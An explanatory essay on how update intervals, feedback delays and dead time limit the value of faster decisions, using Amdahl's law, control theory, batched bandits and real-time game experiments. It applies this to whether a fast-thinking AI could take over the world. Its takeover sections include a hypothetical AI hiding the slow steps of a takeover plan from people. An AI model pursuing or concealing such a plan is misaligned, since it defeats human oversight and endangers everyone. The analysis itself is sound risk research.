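# How the pace of the environment limits the value of fast decisions

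## What the claim says and why it matters for AI takeover

Decision speed is how quickly a person, an organisation or a machine turns information into a choice of action. How much a decision-maker gains from deciding faster depends on how soon its environment allows it to act and how soon it can see the results. This matters wherever machines take over decisions from people, in financial markets, industry and war. In AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, it bears on whether an AI that thinks much faster than people could take control of the world before anyone could stop it.

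Two examples with invented numbers show the difference a program's environment makes. A trading program takes 10 milliseconds to choose an order after a price changes. The exchange accepts orders almost continuously and reports the result 0.1 milliseconds later. Another program plans production for a factory. It occasionally receives sales and defect figures, always on a Wednesday, and needs a day to turn them into a new schedule. The factory changes over its machines only on Mondays, and the figures for the new schedule arrive 58 days after the changeover, on another Wednesday.

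If both programs decided a thousand times faster, the trading program would complete a round in 0.11 milliseconds instead of 10.1, so it could act, see the result and act again about ninety times as often. The factory program would finish its schedule in a minute and a half on Wednesday, but the schedule would then sit until Monday, so a full round would still take nine weeks.

*Decision latency* is the time from receiving information to choosing an action, and it is all that the speed-up changed. The *update interval* is the shortest time between two points at which an action can take effect, which is almost zero at the exchange and a week at the factory. Its inverse, the *environmental clock speed*, is how often the environment accepts an action and changes in response. The *feedback delay* is the time from taking an action to learning its result, which is 0.1 milliseconds at the exchange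 and 58 days at the factory. A *decision cycle* is one full round of observing, deciding, acting and seeing the result, and its *fixed time* is the part that faster thinking does not shorten. At the factory, the fixed time is the whole nine weeks, because the day of planning fell within a wait for Monday that would have happened anyway.

The update interval can be much shorter than the feedback delay. A company can post a thousand letters in an afternoon and wait a month for the answers. Faster thinking gets the letters out sooner, but the company still has no answers to learn from when it writes the last one.

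### The dispute over slow-motion humans

A 2022 exchange sets out both sides of the question as people in AI safety argue it. The researcher Andrew Critch opened it with a short post, *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*. In about twelve years of explaining why AI might endanger humanity, he had found that listeners would ask for a story of how things could go wrong, think of a way to block that story, and feel safe again. He wanted an argument that did not depend on any one story, so he based it on speed. Transistors can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells, he wrote, so digital minds might eventually run 10 million times faster than human ones and experience 10 million subjective years in one calendar year. To such minds, people would look like plants or rocks. The gap would exist whether a single AI or a whole economy of AIs gave the orders.

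To make this vivid, Critch showed people a video of a crowd in extreme slow motion. He put the slowdown at around 100 times, but a commenter calculated from the camera's frame rate that it was probably closer to 26. Critch had tried the argument on about 30 people, half of them with the video, and thought that those who saw it spent more time coming up with dangers of their own. This is informal evidence about persuasion and has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. Critch added in the discussion that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI to be dangerous.

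Nikita Sokolsky, replying to the post, accepted much of it, agreeing that an AI with general human-level abilities would decide at least 100 times faster than people and could deal with all of humanity in parallel. But Sokolsky objected that deciding 100 times faster does not let anyone act 100 times faster in the physical world, for three reasons. First, faster decisions do not speed up machines. A drone under the AI's control would fly and turn no faster than before, and because the AI would probably not fit on board, the radio link would add a delay. Second, any step that relies on people happens at human speed, even if better planning shortens it a little. Third, speed does not help against plans the AI cannot see, which people could make by meeting offline with no electronics in the room.

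Another commenter estimated how much energy faster machines would need. The energy of a moving object grows with the square of its velocity, so a drone that moved 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy. It would also need a million times the power, because the motor must deliver that energy in a hundredth of the time. Engineers design drones to withstand ordinary loads, and no existing power supply has that much to spare. The AI would first have to build better drones and power plants, using the slow equipment already in place.

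Sokolsky's other two points met stronger resistance. One commenter replied that if relying on people slows an AI down, AIs that bypass people will outcompete those that don't, which is not reassuring. On secrecy, the same commenter imagined a war in which one side has a perfectly secure meeting room but only four days a year to think and act, a position few generals would choose. This comparison assumes that the other side can use all 365 of its days, which Sokolsky disputed for anything involving machines or people.

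Some of the disagreement also conflated speed with the number of copies. One commenter imagined an AI organising a revolt by holding thousands of phone conversations at once, with full attention on each. That would be a real advantage, but it comes from running many copies, and each conversation would still move at the pace of the person on the line. Hardly anyone in the exchange denied that the physical world would slow a fast AI down somewhere, but nobody had measured by how much.

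### How fast an AI might think

According to a commenter's reconstruction, Critch's figure of 10 million seems to come from dividing a processor's clock frequency, about 1 gigahertz, by the 100 or so times a second that a neuron can fire. Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) explains why this ratio is the wrong measure. A clock tick lasts a nanosecond, which is too short for any useful piece of an AI's computation. On Nvidia's A100 AI chip, reading from the nearest memory cache takes about 30 ticks. The smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A large language model has something like 100 layers with at least two such multiplications in each, and every multiplication must wait for the one before it. Each token (a word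 or a piece of a word) therefore takes about 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds, which gives about 50 tokens a second.

The chip can serve many requests during the same 20 milliseconds, so its total output is large, but this doesn't make any single line of thought faster. Erdil concluded that the models of the time didn't think faster than humans in any meaningful sense, but were better at doing many things at once.

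Whether that is right depends on how fast humans are assumed to think. Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 forecast *What will GPT-2030 look like* assumed that humans think at 380 words a minute and that an average word is 1.33 tokens long. On those assumptions, Erdil's 50 tokens a second is about 2,250 words a minute, or six times human speed. Steinhardt's median guess for models in 2030 was five times human speed, with a range from half to twenty times.

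Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the more familiar estimate of 10 to 100 times human speed in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what powerful AI could achieve. In a footnote, he bases this on AI systems taking a couple of seconds to read a page and perhaps 20 to write one. If a page holds 500 words, that is a writing speed of 1,500 words a minute, dozens of times faster than a typist but only four times Steinhardt's rate for human thinking. The two estimates differ mainly because Amodei compared models with people reading and writing, while Steinhardt compared them with people thinking. Amodei also observed that larger models run slower and better chips run faster, and that these effects had roughly cancelled so far.

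Figures from 2026 fit that observation. In September, *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, a page from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, listed speeds of 54 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 52 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both at their highest reasoning settings. These models are among the most capable on the market, and their speeds almost exactly match the rate Erdil derived for the hardware and models of 2024. Less capable models can be faster. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* listed 104 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reported more than 1,000 for a small coding model running on specialised Cerebras chips. By Steinhardt's conversion, these rates range from about 6 to about 120 times human thinking speed.

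A model can also generate text quickly and still decide slowly. At 54 tokens a second, a model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it acts takes about a minute and a half to decide. Programs that decide in milliseconds, like the trader in the example above, are usually narrow and do little reasoning.

Models could become much faster. Steinhardt described a way to divide the computation that would in theory make a model *k*² times faster while cutting total output by a factor of *k*. With *k* = 5, a model running at 5 times human speed would reach 125 times human speed and do a day's worth of human thinking in under twelve minutes. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern (2025) listed other methods, including smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, shorter chains of reasoning, and chips with the model permanently wired into the circuits. He guessed that together these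 might cut the time for a programming task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10, though he doubted that anyone would ever need complicated programs that fast.

A commenter on Erdil's post sketched dedicated hardware that would run a million times faster than the brain but use some 300,000 times more silicon than an ordinary chip. Someone replied that on a single chip of about two square kilometres, the size such a design might need, the speed of light alone would limit the clock speed to roughly 300 kilohertz. The first commenter answered that engineers would spread the work over thousands of chips, but conceded that robots could not move, nor cameras gather light, at anything like a million times the speed, and that research would run into physical limits at far lower speed-ups. For a general-purpose AI in the near future, 10 to 100 times human speed is a reasonable working range. The best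 current models are a little below that range when measured by thinking speed.

### Speed and decisive strategic advantage

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one actor to take complete control despite all opposition. Arguments that a single AI could gain one often rely on speed, roughly as follows. An AI that thinks 100 times faster than people has a century of thought for every year its opponents have. It can use that time to out-plan and out-invent them, so it wins before they understand what is happening. Amodei gives a milder version in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" takes ten cognitive actions for each human one, although his definition of such an AI allows that the response time of the physical world may limit it.

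The argument is weakest where it moves from a century of thought to a century's worth of results. Suppose the AI's plan requires it to build factories, then test a weapon, then win over a government, finishing each step before starting the next. The longest chain of steps that must happen one after another is the plan's *critical path*, and it sets the plan's minimum duration. If the steps on that path include three years that faster thinking can't shorten, an AI that thinks infinitely fast still needs three years, and people have that long to notice and respond. If the path runs only through computer networks, the plan might take an afternoon. Anyone who argues that takeover would be rapid therefore has to specify which steps the plan contains and how long each would take if thinking took no time.

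People trying to stop an AI takeover also need time that faster thinking by the AI doesn't shorten. A government that needs six months to agree on a response gains little from the fact that a takeover plan takes three years if it recognises the threat only in the last three months. So a slow environment protects people only to the extent that they can detect a plan and act against it before it finishes, and an AI that expected resistance would have reason to hide the slow steps. If the defenders have AI systems of their own, both sides may think 100 times faster, and neither gains a lead from speed alone.

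### Three versions of the claim

People who say that a slow world limits fast AI may mean any of three things.

Speed can still be useful in slow settings, though some people who make the claim mean that it is worthless there. The factory program could not shorten its nine-week rounds, but it gained almost a full day to plan before each Monday. At its new speed, it could do nearly three years' worth of its old planning in that day. It could compare thousands of schedules in simulation and send the best. If that let it reach a good schedule in three rounds instead of six, it would save 27 weeks. How much trial and error the extra thought can replace depends on how well the program can predict the factory, and in some fields extra thought can replace hardly any.

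A more defensible version of the claim is that fixed waiting time limits how fast a decision-maker can go. With a feedback delay of 0.1 milliseconds, the trading program could complete at most about 101 times as many rounds as it did at first, even if it decided instantly. A simple formula gives the limit for any mix of thinking and waiting. This version is about the decision-maker's pace relative to the world, and it leaves open how valuable each round is.

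The remaining version of the claim is that speed matters only relative to a rival. In a *priority race*, whoever acts first takes the prize however small the lead, so a larger lead may add nothing. Gwern gave the example of a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors using a high-speed camera. It wins every round because it sees the human hand forming a shape and responds in time, and a robot a thousand times faster would win exactly as often. Similarly, if every trader became a thousand times faster, they would still arrive in the same order. A slow process can also begin with a priority race. A patent office may take years to examine an application and still favor the inventor who filed a day earlier, so a long feedback delay does not by itself make a quick decision pointless.

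Evidence on the size of these effects comes from the mathematics of delayed feedback, experiments with AI agents in real-time games, records of traders, surveys of firms, measurements of how long physical and institutional processes take, and cases of cyber attack and military targeting.

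## What the mathematics says about delay and feedback

### The ceiling on speed

Suppose each decision cycle consists of some deciding time *d* followed by some fixed time *f*, so that a round takes *d* + *f*. A decision-maker that thinks *k* times faster needs only *d*/*k* to decide, but the fixed time stays the same. Dividing the old length of a round by the new one gives the speed-up:

speed-up = (*d* + *f*) / (*d*/*k* + *f*)

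As *k* grows, *d*/*k* shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1 + *d*/*f* but never exceeds it. This formula gives the trading program's limit of about 101. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes. The whole trip then takes 72 minutes instead of 180, which is 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop, so faster travel can never make the trip more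 than 3 times faster.

Now take someone who spends one day choosing an action and then waits 90 days for the result. Thinking a thousand times faster reduces the day to a minute and a half, and the round shrinks from 91 days to just over 90. That saves about 1%, and the decision-maker still completes only four rounds a year. The same formula gives these speed-ups for a whole round:

| Share of the round spent deciding | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instantly |
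|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 67% (the shopping trip) | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1.1% (one day in 91) | 1.010 | 1.011 | 1.011 | 1.011 |

Thinking ten times faster removes 90% of the deciding time, and thinking a hundred times faster removes 99%. Whether an AI thinks 10 or 100 times faster than people therefore matters a great deal if deciding takes up almost the whole round, and hardly at all otherwise.

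The formula holds only if deciding and waiting happen one after the other. At the factory they didn't, and faster planning saved no time. The formula also assumes that thinking can't change the fixed time. In the 91-day round, cutting the wait by a tenth would save nine days, nine times as much as instant thinking could. According to the reply on If Anyone Builds It, a fast thinker would put its effort into shortening the wait, by finding quicker experiments or doing without them.

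### The cost of stale information

Speed also lets a decision-maker act before its information goes out of date. A simple model shows how much this is worth. Suppose demand for a product follows a random walk, moving up or down each day by an unpredictable amount that averages zero. Let *s* be the variance (the average squared size) of the daily move. A company observes demand, takes *L* days to choose an order (the decision latency), and then waits *A* days for the order to take effect (the action delay).

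By then, demand has drifted for *L* + *A* days. The daily moves are independent, so their variances add, and the expected squared difference between the demand the company saw and the demand its order meets is *s*(*L* + *A*). Further analysis of the same figures can't reduce this error, because the best forecast of a random walk is its last observed value.

If the goods take 30 days to arrive, cutting the decision latency from one day to zero reduces the squared error from 31*s* to 30*s*, about 3%. If the company instead changes a price on its own website, the action delay is practically zero, and the same cut reduces the error from *s* to zero.

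These percentages may understate the value of a faster decision in the slow case. In both cases the company removes the same amount of squared error, *s*. If its losses grow with the square of the error, as they may when small mistakes are harmless and large ones ruinous, a day saved is worth the same amount of money with or without the 30-day wait. If its losses grow in proportion to the error itself, the value of a day saved depends on how much it reduces the typical error, which is the square root of the squared error. The typical error falls by only about 0.09√*s* in the slow case but by √*s* in the fast one, eleven times as much. So a long action delay always shrinks the share of the error that a faster decision can remove, but whether it also makes speed less valuable depends on how losses grow with error.

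Real demand is rarely a pure random walk, because some of its movement follows seasons, prices or news. If more thinking let the company predict a third of the variance, the squared error would fall by a third, about ten times the reduction from removing the day of latency in the 30-day case. When actions take effect slowly, an AI would usually gain more by using its speed to forecast better than by sending the same order a day earlier.

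### Dead time in control engineering

Engineers who design automatic controllers deal with delay constantly. A controller measures something, such as the temperature of a tank, compares it with a target and adjusts an input, such as a valve. *The SIMC Method for Smooth PID Controller Tuning* (Skogestad and Grimholt, 2012) gives rules for setting the type of controller most common in industry. It describes the process mainly by two durations. The *dead time* is how long nothing happens after the valve moves, for instance because hot water is still travelling down a pipe. The *time constant* is how long the temperature, once it starts to change, takes to cover about 63% of the distance to its new level.

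Dead time, the delay before an action has any observable effect, limits a controller in a way that sluggishness doesn't. In a shower with a long pipe, a person who finds the water cold turns up the heat, feels no change, turns it up again and gets scalded. A controller overcorrects in the same way if it keeps adjusting during the dead time, before the effects of its earlier corrections appear.

Skogestad and Grimholt therefore treat the dead time as unavoidable and let the designer choose only how quickly the process approaches its target afterward. For control that is tight but still tolerates errors in the model, they recommend a response with a time constant equal to the dead time. Teaching slides from NTNU, the Norwegian university where Skogestad works, treat that value as a minimum. Johansson, in *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*, expressed the same limit in terms of the frequency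 of disturbances. If the designer won't let feedback amplify any disturbance more than twofold, a dead time of one minute means the controller can't counteract disturbances that come and go in less than about six minutes. Trying to counteract faster ones makes the controller amplify others.

In these calculations, a digital controller's speed is represented by its sampling period, the time between measurements. Skogestad and Grimholt follow the textbook rule of adding half the sampling period to the dead time, because a measurement is on average half a period old when the controller uses it. Suppose a tank's temperature has a dead time of 60 seconds and a time constant of ten minutes. If the controller samples every 10 seconds, the effective delay is 65 seconds. With the recommended settings, the temperature covers 63% of the way to a new target in twice the effective delay, or 130 seconds.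 A controller a thousand times faster would sample every hundredth of a second and take about 120 seconds, an improvement of 8%. Even faster sampling could not reduce the time below 120 seconds.

A slow controller gains more from faster sampling. If it sampled only every ten minutes, the effective delay would be six minutes and the response would take twelve. Sampling every 10 seconds instead would make the response more than five times faster. Faster sampling helps substantially until the sampling period is a small fraction of the dead time. Once the period is a tenth of the dead time, sampling even faster can reduce the effective delay by at most 5%.

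The controller gets most of the way to the target temperature in two minutes, even though the tank's time constant is ten. It first opens the valve about 4.6 times as far as the new temperature will eventually need, then closes it again. A more sluggish tank would need a bigger initial push, so the heater's power limits how quickly the controller can change the temperature, much as power limited the fast drone in the dispute over Critch's post. More power wouldn't shorten the dead time, but moving the thermometer closer to the heater would.

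Speed is worth much more when the process is unstable, meaning that a small error grows by itself. A stick balanced upright on the palm of a hand is unstable, and short sticks are harder to balance because they fall faster. In the lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020), Åström calculates that the length of the shortest stick a controller can balance reliably, in metres, is about 100 times the square of the controller's delay in seconds. A person whose nerves take 0.07 seconds to respond needs a stick of about half a metre, while a camera system with a delay of 0.02 seconds can manage 4 centimetres. With less than a third of the delay, the camera system can balance a stick less than a tenth as long, which the person could not do reliably with any amount of skill.

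Delay also matters more in an unstable system, where errors compound, than in a random walk. If an error doubles every ten days and an action takes 30 days to work, the error grows eightfold before the action takes effect. One extra day of decision latency makes that 8.6-fold, so removing the day reduces the error by 7%, compared with 3% for the random walk. If the error doubled every day, removing the day would halve it regardless of the action delay. But that would be decisive only if the action also worked quickly, because after 30 days the error would be about a billion times its original size, and halving it would seldom be enough.

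### How many rounds learning takes

The number of rounds matters just as much as how long each one takes. A decision-maker that learns what it needs in three rounds instead of thirty saves far more time than one that thinks instantly. Statisticians study how many rounds learning takes using the *bandit problem*, named after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between finding out which is best and playing the one that looks best so far.

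In a medical version, a doctor has two treatments and a million patients to treat one at a time. *Regret* is the reward lost compared with choosing the best fixed option from the start. If one treatment cures 60% of patients and the other 50%, each patient who gets the worse one adds a tenth of a cure to the regret. Giving it to half of the patients leads to a regret of 50,000 cures.

If the doctor learns each result before treating the next patient, the worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of patients, *T*. Suppose the two treatments differ by a gap *g* in the share of patients cured. The doctor needs about 1/*g*² patients to tell the treatments apart and loses an average of *g* cures for each patient who gets the worse one, so the total loss is about 1/*g*. This loss grows as the gap shrinks, until the gap is about 1/√*T*. At that point, even *T* patients aren't enough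 to detect the gap, and the loss is *T* times the gap, or √*T*. For a million patients, that is about 1,000 cures, ignoring constant factors.

Real trials treat patients in *batches*, choosing the treatments for a whole group before seeing any of that group's results. In *Batched Bandit Problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016) studied how much this worsens results when there are two treatments. Their method gives each treatment to half of a batch, then tests whether one is clearly better. If one is, all later patients get it. If neither is clearly better when the last batch begins, everyone in that batch gets the treatment with the better average so far.

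With a single batch, the doctor learns nothing in time, and the regret can be of the order of *T*. With two, the size of the first batch, *n*, is a compromise. If the treatments differ greatly, half of the first batch suffers for it, at a cost of about *n*. If they differ by only about 1/√*n*, the first batch is too small to show it, and choosing wrongly for everyone else costs about *T*/√*n*. The two costs are equal when *n* is *T*^(2/3), which for a million patients is 10,000, and the regret is then about 10,000 as well. In general, with *M* batches the worst-case regret is about *T* raised to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*)). For a million patients, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the results are:

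| Batches | Worst-case regret | Number of patients treated before each look at the results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | none before the end |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 2,700; 139,000 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000 |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | every patient |

The first look at the results reduces the worst-case regret a hundredfold. After three looks, any amount of further feedback could reduce it only by about another third. Perchet and colleagues showed that about log log *T* batches are enough to reach the best possible rate for *T* patients. By their formula, a million patients need about four batches and a trillion need about five.

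However, the batches must grow in size. With four equal batches, the first would contain 250,000 patients. If one treatment were much better than the other, half of those patients would get the worse one before anyone checked the results.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the results to any number of options and proved lower bounds that match them up to logarithmic factors. About log log *T* batches are enough to get the same regret, and no method can get it with substantially fewer, even if it decides the size of each batch after seeing the earlier results.

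The worst case is a difference between options so small that it is hard to detect. When one option is clearly better, the regret of a learner with unlimited feedback grows only with the logarithm of *T*, much more slowly than √*T*. Matching that takes more batches, though five or six are about enough for a million trials. In the bounds of Gao and colleagues, the part of the regret that depends on the number of batches, *M*, is *T*^(1/*M*). For a million trials, this is 1,000 with two batches, 100 with three, 32 with four and 16 with five, compared with about 14 for unlimited feedback.

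Perchet and colleagues also ran simulations comparing their method with UCB2, an established algorithm that analyses results much more often. UCB2 usually had lower regret, but with normally distributed rewards and between 10,000 and 40,000 trials, their method did better with 5 batches than UCB2 did with about 50. For a study that checks patients for sexually transmitted infections six months after treatment, they calculated that their method would take a year and a half, while UCB2 could need 56 batches and 28 years. If analysing each batch took a day, instant analysis would save three days out of the year and a half.

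### Late results and changing worlds

Many decision-makers can't pause while they wait for results. A website must choose an advertisement for the next visitor before it knows whether the last hundred visitors bought anything. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) analysed decisions made one at a time, where each result arrives some number of decisions later. They found that how much delay worsens decisions depends on whether the world is stable.

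In a *stochastic* problem, each option's rewards come from a fixed probability distribution. A late result is as informative as a fresh one, because the option it describes hasn't changed. Delay adds to the regret only through the poor choices the learner makes while waiting for results. With a million decisions, two options and a delay of 1,000 decisions, the added regret is at most about 1,000, and it doesn't grow if the learner continues for longer.

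In an *adversarial* problem, the rewards can follow any sequence, including one designed to defeat the learner. Delay multiplies the regret in these problems. Joulani and colleagues built on other researchers' method, which runs several copies of a learning algorithm in rotation so that each copy has the result of its last decision before its next turn. With a delay of 1,000 decisions, this takes 1,001 copies. Each copy learns only from its own small share of the decisions, and the total regret rises by a factor of √1,001, from about 1,000 to about 32,000.

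Joulani and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't yet prove this difference for bandits. They had upper bounds on the regret, but matching lower bounds existed only for problems in which the learner also sees the rewards of the options it didn't choose. Later work filled this gap. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin, 2022) gives the best achievable adversarial regret for *K* options and a fixed delay of *d* decisions as about √(*KT*) + √(*dT* log *K*). In the example, that is roughly 1,400 plus 26,000. Strictly speaking, delay adds a separate term here too, but the term keeps growing with the number of decisions, while in a stable world delay adds to the regret only once. The paper's algorithm comes close to the best result in either kind of world without needing advance information about which one it is in.

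Batching feedback increases regret even more in a changing world. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) proves that against an adversary, any learner with *B* batches over *T* trials has a regret of at least the order of *T*/*B*. This is because at least one batch must contain *T*/*B* trials or more, and an adversary can make one option rewarding only during that batch. The learner finds out after the batch ends, when it is too late to benefit. With a million trials and four batches, the regret is about 250,000, against 1,600 in a stable world. With two options, a learner needs at least about 700 batches to match one with unlimited feedback. If it must fix the batch sizes in advance, the paper's formula implies that it needs around 500,000 batches, or one for every two trials.

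A faster AI might hope to overcome delay by making more decisions. Suppose that results take 30 days and a program makes one decision a day for a year. The delay is then 30 decisions out of 365. If the program made a thousand decisions a day, the delay would be 30,000 decisions out of 365,000. The formulas, with constants ignored, give these average losses per decision, as a share of the most that a decision can earn:

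| Source of loss | One decision a day | A thousand a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, without delay | 5% | 0.2% |
| Delay in a stable world, at most | 8% | 8% |
| Delay in an adversarial world | 29% | 29% |

More decisions produce more data, which nearly eliminates the ordinary loss from learning. The loss from delay depends on the share of the year that the 30-day delay takes up, so extra decisions don't change it.

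### From bandits to real contests

These results suggest that reacting fast is less useful than one might expect when the world is stable and many trials can run at once. Someone who runs a million trials in four 91-day batches learns nearly as much in a year as someone who sees every result immediately. If one day of each round goes to deciding, thinking instantly would save only four days a year. But the same result also gives people less reason to hope that a slow world will protect them from a capable AI. If four rounds are enough, an AI that can run enough trials in parallel can still learn despite waiting 90 days for each batch of results. People with the same number of laboratories could learn just as quickly, so the scarce resource is the capacity to run trials.

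Esfandiari and colleagues point out that a trial run in parallel can't benefit from what others in the same batch are finding. Parallel trials are also often impossible. A company with one production line can test only one schedule at a time, and a country can try only one constitution at a time. When each round has room for only one trial, finding a difference of ten percentage points takes on the order of a hundred rounds, or about 25 years if each round lasts 91 days.

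Trials may also interfere with one another, because the learner's actions can change an otherwise stable environment. A treatment given to one patient rarely changes how well it works for the next, but a million test orders on a stock exchange would move the price they were meant to explore. Testing against an opponent also gives away information, since a defender who notices the first batch of attacks may fix the weakness before the second.

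The adversarial results don't fully cover real opponents, who watch and respond, because Masoudian and colleagues assumed an adversary that sets the whole sequence of rewards in advance. Regret is also a lenient standard here, because it compares the learner with the best single option, repeated every time. Repeating any single option may be a poor strategy against an opponent who adapts, so a learner with low regret could still lose.

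Bandit models also leave out things that make thinking valuable. The learner can only choose from a fixed list of options, whereas scientists and generals spend much of their time inventing options and discarding bad ones before they try anything. A fast thinker could do much of this while it waits for feedback, so the models may understate what it gains in a slow environment. The models also leave out rivals and races to be first, so finding the best option a day before a competitor brings no extra reward. Finally, every loss in the models is small and recoverable, while in a real conflict one failed attempt can expose the plan or destroy the side that made it. That risk is a reason to think for longer before the first trial instead of learning from a small pilot.

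Finally, the bandit learner's trials don't build on one another. In a long project, the second stage often can't begin until the first has succeeded, because it uses what the first produced. A plan with ten such stages, each needing four rounds of 91 days, would take about ten years even if every stage had unlimited parallel trials and the planner thought instantly.

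## Experiments with AI agents in games that do not wait

Most tests of AI agents can't measure what speed is worth, because nothing changes in the test until the agent acts. A coding assistant that takes ten minutes to fix a bug, for example, scores the same as one that takes ten seconds. Since 2025, several research groups have run AI models in games that continue while the models think. Researchers can change how often a game updates while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with a factory or a court.

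### How the games work

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three such games for *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. In Freeway, the player crosses several lanes of traffic. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards apples that vanish after a few steps. In Overcooked, the player makes soup in a shared kitchen with a partner that follows a script.

Freeway, Snake and Overcooked all run the same loop. The game sends the agent a description of its current state, and the agent has one update interval to choose an action. If it chooses in time, the game carries out that action. Otherwise the game applies a default, so the player keeps moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake and stands still in Overcooked. The game then advances one step and the loop repeats. An agent that needs more than one interval can keep thinking, but its answer will be based on an earlier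 state of the game.

Wen and colleagues measured the interval between game steps in tokens instead of seconds. The game advances one step each time the agent has generated a set number of tokens. The same answer takes longer on a busy server, so results in seconds would partly reflect the server's load. Token count is a good substitute for time because a model generates tokens at a nearly constant rate. When the researchers timed their models, the running time rose almost perfectly in line with the token count, at 0.047 seconds per token. At that rate, their fastest game, with 4,000 tokens per step, moves about once every three minutes, and their slowest, with 32,000, about once every 25 minutes. Both would be very slow for a person, and even the fastest is fast only for a model that reasons at length.

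### Slow and fast thinkers

The researchers compared three kinds of agent. The planning agent used DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, to work out several moves at a time. The reactive agent used DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose one move per step. A two-thread agent called AgileThinker ran both models at once, and the fast one chose each move after reading whatever the slow one had written so far. These are the average scores at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best result that any agent achieved:

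| Tokens per step | Approximate time per step | Planning agent | Two-thread agent | Reactive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 25 minutes | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 16,000 | 13 minutes | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| 8,000 | 6 minutes | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 4,000 | 3 minutes | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Slowing the game eightfold is equivalent to making the agent think eight times faster, so the table also shows how much a faster agent would gain. If the planning agent became eight times faster in the 4,000-token game, its score should rise from 0.05 to 0.92. Most of that gain would come from the second doubling of speed, which would raise the score from 0.11 to 0.77. Speeding the agent up more than eightfold could add at most another 0.08.

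The reactive agent always finishes in time, so its score is the same at every setting. At 32,000 tokens per step, it has at least eight times as long as it needs but still scores less than half as much as the planning agent. An agent gains nothing by finishing early if it doesn't use the spare time to think.

At that slow end, the planning agent slightly outscored even the two-thread agent overall, because it was not penalized for thinking slowly. It did better in Snake (0.96 against 0.83) but worse in Overcooked (0.84 against 0.91), and each score averages only 32 runs. A repeat on hard games with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave a similar result, with averages of 0.81 for the planning agent and 0.77 for the two-thread agent. There, the reactive agent slightly beat the two-thread agent at 4,000 tokens per step, by 0.42 to 0.39. Combining fast and slow thinking therefore seems to help most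 at intermediate speeds.

The reactive agent's performance depends mostly on the game's difficulty. At 8,000 tokens per step, it scored 0.89 on easy games, about the same as the two-thread agent. On hard games it scored 0.15, while the two-thread agent scored 0.50. In one Snake game, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple and was trapped three moves later. The slow model had identified the trap, but its warning was useful only to an agent that could also move in time.

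*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports an even sharper reversal with newer models and a real clock. It compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, which only scores a given list of options and took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they paused for each response, but when they kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. Among the models that answered in under a second, though, being faster didn't reliably help. The fastest, at 0.25 seconds, averaged 7.4 points, while the highest-scoring took 0.82 seconds and averaged 16.6.

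### Street Fighter and the 200-millisecond limit

A game can also limit how often an agent can act. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models fight each other in Street Fighter, where each action takes about 200 milliseconds. The game therefore accepts about five actions a second, and the researchers concluded that reducing a model's latency below 200 milliseconds brings no further benefit.

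Kang and colleagues made a model with 3 billion parameters faster by storing more and more of its numbers with fewer bits. Each faster version fought the original, which took 349 milliseconds per decision. This kind of compression can damage a model, so they tracked the damage with *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Latency (milliseconds) | Perplexity | Matches won |
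|---|---|---|
| 222 | 6.9 | 72.5% |
| 207 | 7.0 | 77.5% |
| 200 | 9.0 | 80% |
| 192 | 11.6 | 62.5% |
| 178 | 17.4 | 12.5% |
| 153 | not measurable | 0% |

The experiment didn't test the 200-millisecond limit, because no version in the table was both faster than that and undamaged. The win rate peaks at exactly 200 milliseconds and then falls to zero, probably because the fastest versions could no longer play. If extra speed had merely stopped helping, the win rate would have leveled off. The peak may also be chance, since with 40 matches per pairing, the rise from 72.5% to 80% is a difference of three wins.

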